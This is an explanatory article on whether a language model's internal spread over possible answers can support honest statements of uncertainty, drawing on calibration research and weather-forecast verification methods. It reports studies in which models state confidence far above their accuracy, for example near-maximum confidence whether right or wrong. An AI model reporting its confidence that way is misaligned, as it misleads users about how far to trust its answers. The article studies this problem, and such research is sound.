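# Can a Language Model's Internal Spread over Possible Answers Support Honest Statements of Uncertainty?

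## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, picking each piece at random according to probabilities it computes, so the same model can answer the same question in several ways. Researchers who work on uncertainty estimation try to use this variation, and the internal computation behind it, to produce a number or sentence that shows readers how far to trust an answer. Some of them study whether a model's internal signals are good enough for this purpose and whether the model could report them truthfully.

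Suppose someone asks a model what year a minor nineteenth-century treaty came into force, and repeats the question 50 times, each time in a fresh conversation. The model answers 1887 in 35 conversations, 1889 in 10 and 1878 in 5, and gives its confidence as 95% every time.

Which number, if any, measures the model's uncertainty? An ordinary user sees only the 95%. But the model gives 95% for three different years, and at most one of them is correct, so at most 35 of the 50 replies are correct. A model that behaved this way on every question would be right at most 70% of the time. The 70% is a better candidate, but it describes only how often the model gives its most common answer. The treaty may have come into force in 1889, or in a year that none of the replies gave.

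Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) ran this comparison on real models in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They assembled 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. They asked models for a best guess with a percentage attached, then separately asked each question 100 times and recorded the share of responses that gave the most common answer. The models' percentages consistently overstated their accuracy. Answers with larger shares were more often correct, and for o1-preview, the most accurate model tested, the share roughly matched the accuracy.

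### Tokens, sampling and the outcome distribution

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the text so far, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then samples, meaning it picks one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

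A setting called temperature adjusts the odds. The software divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities, so a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and a lower one makes the most likely token even more likely. If the three years above were single tokens with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 would make them roughly 91%, 7% and 2%. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so all 50 conversations give 1887, even though the model itself is the same. Any measure of how much a model's answers vary therefore depends on the temperature, which differs between experiments. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1, while the experiments in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) used 15 at temperature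 0.5.

The outcome distribution is the set of probabilities of the different final answers a model would give if run many times from the same point. In the treaty case, 50 runs gave estimates of about 70%, 20% and 10%. The spread is how widely the probability is distributed across different answers. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings that give the same answer, so Nakkiran and colleagues group replies by meaning, often with the help of a second language model, before they count.

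The phrase "from the same point" matters most when a model writes a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before a final answer. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) restarted GPT-3.5 from successive tokens of its own reasoning and recorded the final answers. On one trivia question, the leading answer was the actress Robin Tunney, which was correct, until the 34th token. At that token the distribution became concentrated on Mia Sara, which was wrong. Someone who looked only at the end of that text would have seen a distribution concentrated on the wrong answer, with no sign that the correct one had led earlier.

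### Hidden states, probes and steering

A language model processes text through a series of stages, called layers, to produce next-token scores. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state or activation. Everything the model has extracted from the text so far, including any information about how the text might continue, has to be in these lists.

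A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some quantity from a model's hidden states, leaving the model unchanged. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, trained probes to predict the outcome distribution of a small (3-billion-parameter) Llama model from its hidden state partway through a chain of thought. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains this information, but does not show whether the model uses it.

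Steering tests that by adding a direction, which is also a list of numbers, to the hidden states during a run and checking whether the output changes. Zur and colleagues calculated their direction by averaging hidden states over 500 runs that ended in a chosen answer and subtracting the average over 500 runs that ended in other answers. In their main example, a word problem about the profit or loss on a book, adding the direction could pull the model towards the chosen answer until the model wrote the word "loss", but had almost no effect after that. Both techniques need access to a model's internals, so most of the experiments use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These models are mostly modest in size.

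Anthropic's developer documentation describes pretraining as the initial stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text to predict the next word. A model with only this training is a base model, and it is not inherently good at answering questions. Developers then train it further, often by reinforcement learning, to produce an instruction-tuned model, the kind people chat with. This further training can disturb the model's probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models answered directly, the share of the top answer was usually close to the model's accuracy, but in many instruction-tuned models it was too high.

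### Three things called confidence

Papers on this subject use "confidence" for at least three measurements.

Token probability comes directly from the model's next-token calculation. It is easiest to interpret when one token is the whole answer, as with the letter in a multiple-choice test. In free text, it mixes uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about how to word it. After a chain of thought, it can also be close to 100% because the reasoning has already settled what the last few tokens will be.

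The 70% in the treaty case measures agreement among repeated samples. This measure avoids the wording problem but requires running the model dozens of times for one answer.

Stated confidence (here, the 95%) is a percentage or a hedge such as "probably" that the model writes in its output. The model generates it token by token like any other text, so it need not equal either of the other two figures. In the tests reported in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), on models including the small Gemma-3-4B, average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above average token probability and 60 to 78 points above accuracy on the same questions.

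Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that stated confidence is more than a noisy copy of token probability. In Gemma 3 27B, the hidden states that feed the stated rating explained a substantial part of its variation that token probabilities did not. Correcting the stated rating for noise therefore may not recover the token probability. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that prompting a model to reflect its internal probabilities does not by itself make the stated figure follow them.

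Newer and larger models still overstate their confidence, though how much now depends heavily on the task. In the question-answering audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave its answers a confidence of about 98 out of 100 but was right about 82% of the time. The gap was smaller for Anthropic's Fable 5. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. Its average stated chance of resolving one was 62%, and it resolved about 10%. But when GPT-5.6-sol had to spot AI-generated portraits, its average stated confidence was within a tenth of a percentage point of its accuracy (*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, 2026).

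### From spread to honest statement

For the spread over answers to support an honest statement of uncertainty, five things have to be true:

1. The spread exists: run again from the same point, the model would sometimes give a different final answer.
2. Hidden states carry it.
3. It matches how often the model is right, the property that forecasters call calibration.
4. It can reach the output, as a number or in words.
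5. The resulting statement counts as honest.

Any of the later ones can fail while the earlier ones hold.

For short factual questions, the probes in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) could predict from the hidden state at the question's last token, before the model had written anything, whether its answers would vary widely in meaning. On hard mathematics, a model that reasons step by step also reaches varying answers, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that it usually can't predict its final answer before reasoning. They tested this on school-level problems by training a small add-on to produce the distribution of final answers directly from the question. Where the add-on did badly, how often the model gave an answer also tended to be a poor guide to whether that answer was correct. This is indirect evidence about hidden states, and it concerns only the moment before reasoning begins.

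A model's hidden states may accurately encode its spread over answers even when that spread is a poor guide to the truth. *Too Consistent to Detect* uses the term "self-consistent errors" for cases where all 15 samples agree with the model's default answer and that answer is wrong. In such a case, a probe that reported no spread would be reading the model correctly. Reasoning seems to make such agreement more common among the errors that remain. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. On one mathematics benchmark, turning reasoning on raised the chance that two wrong answers to a problem matched from 0.30 to 0.49 in the 32-billion-parameter model, and the chance rose in all ten of Althoubi's comparisons. The models were also wrong less often with reasoning on, so agreement is still some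 evidence that an answer is correct, but it is weaker evidence than it looks.

The model must also be able to express its internal spread in words. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, wanted models to write sentences such as "I'm 75% sure that it's Paris", followed by the other cities they might have named. They used 50 sampled answers as a stand-in for the internal distribution and measured how much of its information a written summary conveyed. Even reasoning models did poorly unaided. They could write a faithful summary when the experimenters showed them sampled answers, which suggests that the difficulty lay in accessing the distribution rather than describing it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time,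 whether they were right or wrong, even though probes on their hidden states could partly separate right answers from wrong ones.

Even if a model could put its spread into words, the figure it writes may not come from that spread. A model that gets 70% of treaty dates right might learn to write "70%" after every treaty date. Over many questions the figure would match its accuracy, but it would be the same whether 50 replies to a question agreed or varied widely. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) similarly warn in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that a model could achieve calibration by imitating a well-calibrated person, and its statements would then misrepresent its own internal state.

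### The 2022 starting points

Lin and colleagues' May 2022 paper is the starting point for work on stated confidence. They trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label. The label was the model's accuracy on that type of problem. They admitted this was crude, since "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low label just because GPT-3 was bad at most two-digit multiplication. In one version the labels were words, and arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than "low" and "high".

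The trained model stayed moderately calibrated on new kinds of arithmetic. Its written probabilities were more accurate than those taken from token probabilities on questions with several correct answers, but the plain token probability of the answer did better on multiplication and division. A probe on GPT-3 embeddings (numerical summaries of a text) could partly separate correct answers from incorrect ones, which is tentative evidence that training had taught GPT-3 to express in words something it already computed.

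Two months later, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) did the same for the internal side. The researchers, at Anthropic, studied models of up to 52 billion parameters, mostly base models, and gave honesty as their motive. In one experiment, they gave the model a question and one of its own answers, then measured the probability it assigned to the option "True". This is a token probability too, but it concerns whether the answer is correct, which largely avoids the wording problem. Performance improved when the model was also given several other answers it had sampled for the same question.

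In another experiment, the researchers trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether their own answers would be correct. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, they added the question to the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The training altered the whole model along with the added classifier, so this was not yet strictly a probe. On unseen trivia questions, the predictions matched well with how often the models were right. On other kinds of task, the probabilities were often badly off, usually too low.

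Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that a model might simply have learned which questions are hard for everybody. To test this, they compared two models of similar ability with different training data, and found each somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. Owain Evans, one of Lin's co-authors, gave them another difficult case. If a model picks integers at random when asked for any composite number from 1 to 100, it will be right about three times in four and will appear to "know" the answer with 75% probability. Kadavath and colleagues had also tried having the model write its chance of success as a percentage. They saw no major gains in early experiments and set the idea aside, though they thought it worth returning to.

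## How weather forecasters check a probability

Meteorologists have published probabilities for decades and have developed ways to judge how good they are. The basic methods require only a list of the stated probabilities and a list of what then happened, so they apply to a language model's answers as easily as to rain forecasts. A few methods work only for quantities with a numerical order, such as temperature, and must be replaced when the answers are names or places.

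### Why one forecast is not enough

Leutbecher (2024), in *Ensemble Verification I*, a course from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), asks whether a forecast that gave a 10% probability of rain was good if it then rained. Of the choices "yes", "no" and "I don't know", the last is correct. Rain should fall on about one in ten days with a 10% forecast, and this may have been one of them. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

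Forecasters can check their probabilities once they have made many forecasts. They take all the days on which they gave a 10% chance of rain and count how many were wet. If about 10% were, and the proportions also match for forecasts of 20%, 30% and so on, the forecasts are reliable, or calibrated. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, explains that this check suits weather forecasting because weather services issue forecasts for years under fairly steady conditions and build up large archives, whereas early research on scoring dealt with the judgements of human experts. A benchmark of several thousand questions with known answers provides a similar archive for a language model.

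The check pools all the forecasts in the archive, and *Forecast verification*, a reference website written by meteorologists, warns that pooling unlike cases can hide differences between them. For example, a language model that is overconfident about treaties and underconfident about capital cities could look reliable when questions on both topics are checked together.

### Reliability, resolution and sharpness

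Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and 35 of those are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.5, and 25 of those are right.

A reliability diagram plots how often the event happened against the forecast probability. Forecasters divide the probabilities into bins, such as 5–15% and 15–25%, and plot one point for each bin, often with the number of cases beside it. If the forecasts are perfectly reliable, all the points lie on the diagonal. In the example, the 0.5 group is on the diagonal, but the 0.9 group is at 0.7, well below it, so the model's confidence there was too high.

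Resolution measures how well the forecasts sort cases into groups whose outcomes differ in frequency. The model was right 60% of the time overall, but 70% of the time in one group and 50% in the other, so it has some resolution. Resolution doesn't depend on the probabilities assigned to the groups. If the model had written 0.2 wherever it wrote 0.9, its resolution would be the same, but its reliability would be far worse.

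Sharpness is how close the forecasts are to 0 or 1, regardless of the outcomes. A model that gives every answer a probability of 99% is very sharp, even if half its answers are wrong.

Reliability alone is easy to achieve. Meteorologists call the long-run frequency of an event its climatology, and Leutbecher notes that always forecasting this frequency is perfectly reliable as long as the climate stays the same. In the example, this would mean giving all 100 answers a confidence of 0.6, which is reliable but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

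Forecasters therefore aim to be as sharp as calibration allows, a goal that Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, trace to a 2007 paper by Gneiting and colleagues. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that a sharp forecast is not trustworthy unless it is also calibrated, and that a calibrated forecast can still be uninformative if it lacks sharpness. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) shows that the sharper of two calibrated forecasts is also the one with the better average score. This does not hold for miscalibrated forecasts, where extra sharpness may just be extra overconfidence. For instance, the model in the example is sharper at 0.9 than it would be at 0.7, but its forecasts are worse.

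Papers can define "sharpness" differently, so it helps to check each paper's definition. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) uses it for how much the outcomes still vary once the forecast is known, a quantity that falls as forecasts improve.

### ECE and AUROC

Machine-learning papers usually report two other numbers. One is expected calibration error (ECE), which summarizes the reliability diagram. It is the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, averaged across the bins with each bin weighted by its number of answers. In the example, the gap is 0.2 for half the answers and zero for the other half, so the ECE is 0.10.

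ECE ignores resolution, so a model that gets 60% of its answers right can score zero by giving every answer a confidence of 0.6. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. For example, a bin from 0.6 to 0.7 might hold equal numbers of answers at 0.62, of which 70% are right, and at 0.68, of which 60% are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 65%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though the model is less accurate where it is more confident.

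AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example has 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has higher confidence in 875 pairs, and the two tie in 1,150. The AUROC is therefore (875 + 575) / 2,400, or about 0.60, compared with 0.5 for confidence assigned at random.

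AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it doesn't measure reliability. A model that wrote 0.99 and 0.98 in place of 0.9 and 0.5 would still get an AUROC of 0.60. *Forecast verification* therefore describes AUROC as a measure of potential usefulness, since someone could still correct the probabilities. A low ECE with an AUROC near 0.5 is a warning sign, because the model's confidence matches its average accuracy but carries little other information.

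### The Brier score and Murphy's decomposition

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, reflects both reliability and resolution. For each answer, take the difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *y* (1 if right, 0 if wrong), square it, and average over all the answers:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

A perfect score is zero. In the example, each of the 35 correct answers at 0.9 adds 0.01, each of the 15 wrong answers at 0.9 adds 0.81, and each of the 50 answers at 0.5 adds 0.25. The total is 25, which divided by 100 answers gives a score of 0.25.

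In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split this score into parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the squared gap between the probability and the observed frequency in each group, averaged over the answers: ½ × (0.9 − 0.7)² + ½ × (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0.02. In this formula it is a penalty, so lower is better.
- Resolution is the squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency: ½ × (0.7 − 0.6)² + ½ × (0.5 − 0.6)² = 0.01. Higher is better.
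- Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by its complement: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It depends only on the outcomes.

Together they give 0.02 − 0.01 + 0.24 = 0.25.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that each part is also the difference between the scores of two forecasts. The forecasts compared include one that always gives the overall frequency, or base rate, and a recalibrated one that replaces each probability with the frequency observed when the model gave it. Here, recalibration changes 0.9 to 0.7 and leaves 0.5 unchanged.

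| Confidence given | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 (the model) | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 and 0.5 (recalibrated) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Always 0.6 (base rate) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Reliability is the 0.02 by which recalibration improves the score, and resolution is the 0.01 by which the recalibrated forecasts beat the base rate. The model's probabilities contain some information about which answers are right, but its overconfidence worsens the score by twice as much as that information improves it. The model therefore scores worse than someone who says 0.6 every time.

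Zhu and Ebert, two forecast-verification specialists, note that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. To get below 0.23, the model would need more information about which of its answers are right. Bröcker proves that a forecast produced from another forecast, even by adding randomness, cannot have more resolution than the original. So if a model based its stated confidence only on its spread over answers, that confidence could not separate right answers from wrong ones any better than the spread does.

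The recalibrated score of 0.23 is somewhat optimistic. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that this kind of calculation overestimates what recalibration can achieve, because it uses the same record to make the correction and to test it. If every forecast had a different probability, each group would hold one case, and recalibration would turn every forecast into a perfect 0 or 1. Chance also affects the results more when groups are small. With 50 answers in each group, chance is very unlikely to explain an accuracy of 70% where the model gave 90%. But the 20-point difference in accuracy between the groups is only about twice its standard error, and all the resolution depends on that difference.

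Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare because the score from always giving the base rate varies. It is 0.24 when a model is right 60% of the time, but about 0.05 when it is right 95% of the time. The Brier skill score adjusts for this by dividing the model's score by that of a reference forecast and subtracting the result from 1. With the base rate as reference, the model in the example gets 1 − 0.25/0.24, or about −0.04. Siegert warns that the base rate is often too easy a reference. For European summer temperatures, a simple forecast based on the previous year's temperature clearly beat the climatology. A comparable reference for a language model might be its average accuracy on each topic, which requires no knowledge of the particular question.

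### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probability they actually believe. It is strictly proper if every other probability does worse. Suppose the chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster says *p*. The expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²
= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on *p*, and (*p* − *q*)² is smallest when *p* = *q*, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

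Some natural-looking scores fail this test, such as the absolute difference between *p* and *y*. Someone who believes the chance is 70% then expects a score of 0.42 for saying 0.7 and 0.30 for saying 1, so false certainty earns the better, lower score. ECE is also an unsafe target because, in the example, it is zero whether the model gives 0.7 and 0.5 or gives 0.6 throughout, which discards what the model knows. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen link proper scores to honesty through Murphy's 1993 idea that a forecast should be consistent with the forecaster's own judgement.

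Another proper score, the logarithmic score, is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is infinite if that probability was zero. This matters when researchers estimate probabilities from samples, because a true answer that never appears in 50 samples gets an estimated probability of zero.

### Ensembles: when many runs give a probability

Small errors in the starting conditions of a weather forecast grow the further ahead the forecast goes. Forecasting centres therefore run a model many times, with small differences in the starting conditions or in the model's random numbers. Together the runs are called an ensemble, and each run is a member. If 35 of 50 members predict a temperature above 25°C tomorrow, the raw probability of that event is 70%. The 50 conversations about the treaty are an ensemble in the same sense, with the same question of whether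 the members vary as much as they should.

*Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) points out that meteorologists use "reliability" in two ways. It can mean that probabilities match frequencies, as above, or that the truth is statistically indistinguishable from the ensemble members, as if it were one more run of the model.

A rank histogram tests whether the observed value is distributed like another member of the ensemble. For each forecast, forecasters sort the members from lowest to highest and record where the observed value falls among them. With 50 members there are 51 possible places, including below them all and above them all. If the observed value is like another member, every place is equally likely, so over many forecasts the histogram is flat and the observed value falls outside the whole ensemble about 4% of the time (2 places in 51).

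A U-shaped histogram means the truth falls at or beyond the edges of the ensemble too often because the members are too alike. Meteorologists call this underdispersion, the ensemble version of overconfidence. A dome shape means the members vary too much, and a lopsided histogram means they are biased, for example too warm. Siegert cites work showing that unreliable ensembles can also produce a flat histogram, so a flat histogram does not prove that an ensemble is reliable.

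The spread-skill relation makes a similar comparison with two numbers. For weather, spread is the standard deviation of the members around their mean. "Skill", confusingly, is an error: the root-mean-square difference between the ensemble mean and the truth. Suppose the truth and all *K* members come independently from the same distribution, with variance σ². The truth then varies around the centre of that distribution with variance σ². The ensemble mean, as an average of *K* draws, varies around it with variance σ²/*K*. The expected squared difference between the two is σ²(1 + 1/*K*), so

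skill ≈ √((*K* + 1)/*K*) × spread.

The square root corrects for the ensemble's finite size, raising the ratio of spread to skill by 22% for two members but only 1% for 50. Rozet, Ohana and colleagues (2025) use this correction in *Lost in Latent Space* to test neural networks that simulate fluids. A corrected ratio below 1 means that the ensemble is underdispersed or biased, and a ratio above 1 means that it is overdispersed. They stress that a ratio of 1 is necessary for a perfect forecast but does not guarantee one.

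The relation between spread and error holds for averages over many forecasts. According to the Glossary of Meteorology's entry *Spread skill correlation*, the two may be only weakly correlated even in a perfect model, because spread estimates the expected error, not the error in a particular case. Similarly, a language model's top answer to a question may be right even if its answers vary widely.

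### AI weather models and post-processing

Many recent weather models are neural networks, and their developers test them with these tools. In *FourCastNet 3*, Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) trained a network with ensembles of 16 members and tested it with ensembles of 50 on weather from 2020. Its spread-skill ratios approached 1. The rank histograms showed slightly too much variation among the members in the first 24 hours and too little after that, but they gradually flattened.

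In *Xaurora*, Walt, Kofinas and colleagues (2026) adapted a network that gave a single forecast to produce an ensemble. The ensemble was generally underdispersed, especially in the first days, but its ratio of spread to error rose to about 1 by day 15. Part of the reason for the underdispersion may be that all the members start from the same estimate of the current weather, so the ensemble leaves out uncertainty about that estimate.

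Forecasters can correct a biased or underdispersed ensemble afterwards, which they call post-processing. One standard method, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), replaces the members with a normal distribution:

mean = *a*₀ + *a*₁ × ensemble mean
variance = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × ensemble variance

Forecasters fit the four constants to past forecasts and observations. If an ensemble is always one degree too warm, *a*₀ can subtract the extra degree, and *b*₀ and *b*₁ can widen an ensemble that is too narrow.

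In *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026) applied post-processing to ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS-CRPS. They fitted the constants to British temperatures from October 2024 and tested them on the following three months. Post-processing improved the forecasts at every lead time, about as much as it improves physics-based ensembles.

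They also applied Murphy's decomposition to the uncorrected forecasts. Resolution generally fell as the forecasts extended further ahead, while reliability showed no clear trend. The longer-range forecasts were therefore worse mainly because they separated cases less well. Blending the AI ensemble with the UK Met Office's physics-based one gave better resolution than either had alone. Blending can improve resolution in a way recalibration cannot, because a second model with different errors can add information.

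Walt and colleagues corrected their ensemble by multiplying each member's difference from the ensemble mean by a factor that depended on the spatial scale and the lead time. They fitted the factors to 2021 and tested them on 2022. Average spread then matched average error much better, and a proper score for numerical forecasts improved by up to 15%. But the ensemble stayed overconfident in regions where its members hardly differed, because multiplying a small difference still gives a small one. The self-consistent errors described earlier are an extreme version of this problem in language models. Every sample gives the same wrong answer, so this correction cannot help because there is no spread to increase.

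### Answers with no numerical order

Some of these tools do not carry over to most questions put to a language model. If half the samples name Robin Tunney and half name Mia Sara, there is no rank histogram, because neither answer is higher than the other. EMOS cannot be used either, because names cannot be averaged or shifted by a constant. Treaty dates can be averaged, but the average of 1887 and 1889 is 1888, which is a different claim rather than a compromise. The reliability diagram, the Brier score, proper scoring and recalibration all carry over, because they need only probabilities and outcomes.

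The idea that the truth should behave like one more sample also carries over. If it does, a random sample matches the truth as often as two random samples match each other. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the chance that two samples match is

0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54.

A random sample should therefore be right 54% of the time, compared with 70% for the top answer. Comparing the agreement between pairs with the accuracy of the top answer would be a mistake, because the two differ even for a perfectly calibrated model.

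The pair-agreement test needs many questions, just as checking a weather forecaster needs many forecasts. If pairs of samples agree more often than single samples are right, the model's answers are underdispersed. Lowering the temperature can cause this by itself. Suppose the probabilities of the three single-token answers in the earlier example are calibrated at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become 91%, 7% and 2%, so pairs agree 83% of the time, but a random sample is right only 65% of the time. A finding that a model's spread is calibrated therefore applies only to the temperature at which the researchers drew the samples.

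The test needs its own correction for a finite number of samples, because a sample always matches itself. Only pairs made of two separate samples should count. In the treaty example, with counts of 35, 10 and 5, the share of these pairs that agree is (35 × 34 + 10 × 9 + 5 × 4) / (50 × 49), or about 53%. Squaring the observed shares and adding them gives 54%, which slightly overestimates how often two new samples would agree.

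Pair agreement is closely related to the spread-skill relation. If each answer is written as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place of the chosen option, the average of these lists is the outcome distribution, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The variance of the samples around that average is 1 − 0.54 = 0.46, which is also the chance that two samples disagree. *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) proves that the disagreement rate equals this variance, and that the error rate is half the average squared distance between a sample and the truth. So when the disagreement rate equals the error rate, the spread equals the squared error of the average, as it does for a reliable weather ensemble.

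The test came into machine learning through work on groups of separately trained neural networks. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proved that if such a group is calibrated, two of its networks disagree, on average, as often as one of them is wrong. This was attractive because disagreement can be measured without knowing the right answers. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, showed that the result applies to any model that gives probabilities, even a single network. But they also called the approach circular, because checking that a model is calibrated on new questions requires the right answers. In their experiments, calibration was worse where the networks disagreed more, even on data like the training data. Measuring how often a language model's samples agree therefore can't replace checking whether its answers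 are right.

A model can pass the test without being calibrated, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose that on half the questions the samples always agree and are right 80% of the time. On the other half, two samples agree 20% of the time and a random sample is right 40% of the time. Agreement and accuracy both average 60%, although the model is overconfident on the first half and underconfident on the second.

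### Calibrating the top answer or the whole distribution

ECE, as Kirsch and Gal define it, covers only the top answer. If a model gives its three answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on each of 100 questions, and the top answer is right on 70 of them, the ECE is zero regardless of how often the other two are right. If the second answer is right on 20 of the remaining questions and the third on 10, the whole distribution is calibrated, and an answer sampled from it is right 54% of the time. If the second and third answers are never right, a sampled answer is right only 49% of the time.

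Bröcker's definition of reliability rules this out. It requires that whenever the forecast probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the outcomes occur in those proportions. This is hard to check when the answers are free text, because few questions produce the same set of probabilities and each question has its own possible answers. Class-aggregated calibration is a more practical condition that still guarantees pair agreement. To test it, researchers pool every answer that received a probability of, say, 20%, whatever the question and whether or not it was the top answer, and check that about 20% are right.

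How much of a model's distribution must be calibrated depends on what it tells the user. If it says "I'm 70% sure it was 1887", only the probability of its top answer has to be calibrated. If it adds "and if not, it was probably 1889", the probabilities of its other answers have to be calibrated too.

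## Measuring a model's spread over future answers and finding it in hidden states

To check whether a model's outcome distribution is calibrated, researchers first need to know the distribution. Calculating it exactly is infeasible because the number of texts a model could write grows exponentially with their length. Researchers instead estimate it by running the model many times, which takes a lot of compute. They are interested in hidden states largely because they hope a probe could give the same information from a single run.

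### Forking Paths Analysis

The treaty example estimates the distribution at one point, before the model has written anything. Bigelow and colleagues estimated it at every token of an answer, to find out where it changes. Their method, Forking Paths Analysis, works as follows:

1. Let the model answer the question once, with its reasoning, and record the probabilities of the likeliest tokens at each position. This text is the base path.
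2. At each position, list the tokens that had a probability of at least 5%, up to a maximum of ten.
3. For each listed token, take the base path up to that position, add the token, and have the model write the rest 30 times.
4. Extract the final answer from each continuation, with the help of a second language model.
5. Combine the final answers into one distribution for each position, giving more weight to continuations that follow a likelier token.

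In symbols, the outcome distribution at position *t* is

*o*(*t*) = Σ *p*(*w*) × *o*(*t*, *w*).

The sum runs over the listed tokens *w*. The model gives token *w* the probability *p*(*w*) at that position, and *o*(*t*, *w*) is the distribution of final answers among the continuations that begin with *w*. Suppose two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If 27 of 30 continuations of the more likely token end in "1887", and 6 of 30 continuations of the other do, the probability of 1887 at that position is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

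Bigelow and colleagues define *o*(*t*, *w*) as a sum over continuations, each weighted by its probability. This is exact if the sum covers every possible continuation. In a random sample, likely continuations already appear more often, so the unweighted share of samples that give each answer estimates the same quantity. Weighting the samples by probability as well would count that probability twice.

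In the last stage, the researchers look for sudden changes. They reduce each distribution to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start of the text, and fit a series of straight lines to these numbers. A statistical model then estimates how many breaks there are and where they fall. This test would miss a switch between two answers that are equally far from the starting distribution. The researchers found at least one break, with 90% confidence, in 63% of GPT-3.5's texts on a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% on a broad multiple-choice exam, and about 30% on mathematical word problems and multi-step trivia. They found none on a simple coin-flip puzzle.

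Some breaks come where a reader would expect them. In one physics question, GPT-3.5 wrote an equation that works out to 8.9, the correct option, but then gave the token "9" a probability of 54% and "8" only 29%. It wrote 9.8, and the distribution over answers became concentrated on the wrong option. Other breaks come in less expected places. In a word problem about electricity use, an opening bracket after "weekly consumption" led mostly to the answer $3,528, while "by" led mostly to $504. The correct answer, 21, was the most likely at the start of the text but had disappeared by the end.

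In the question about the actress Robin Tunney, the model's confidence in its answer was about 40% at the first token and close to 100% at the last. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) formally defines the sequence of distributions along a text. A method that needs less compute, which *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares with probes, interrupts the reasoning and forces an immediate answer. This measures what the model would answer at that point, which can differ from the answer it would have reached if it had kept reasoning.

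### Cost and sampling noise

Analysing one GPT-3.5 answer took about a million tokens and cost about $2, so Bigelow and colleagues used only about 30 questions per task. Both the number of continuations and their average length grow with the length of the base path, so the total number of tokens grows with the square of that length. A 150-token answer with two candidate tokens at each position requires 9,000 continuations averaging 75 tokens, or 675,000 tokens. A chain of thought 100 times as long would require 6.75 billion.

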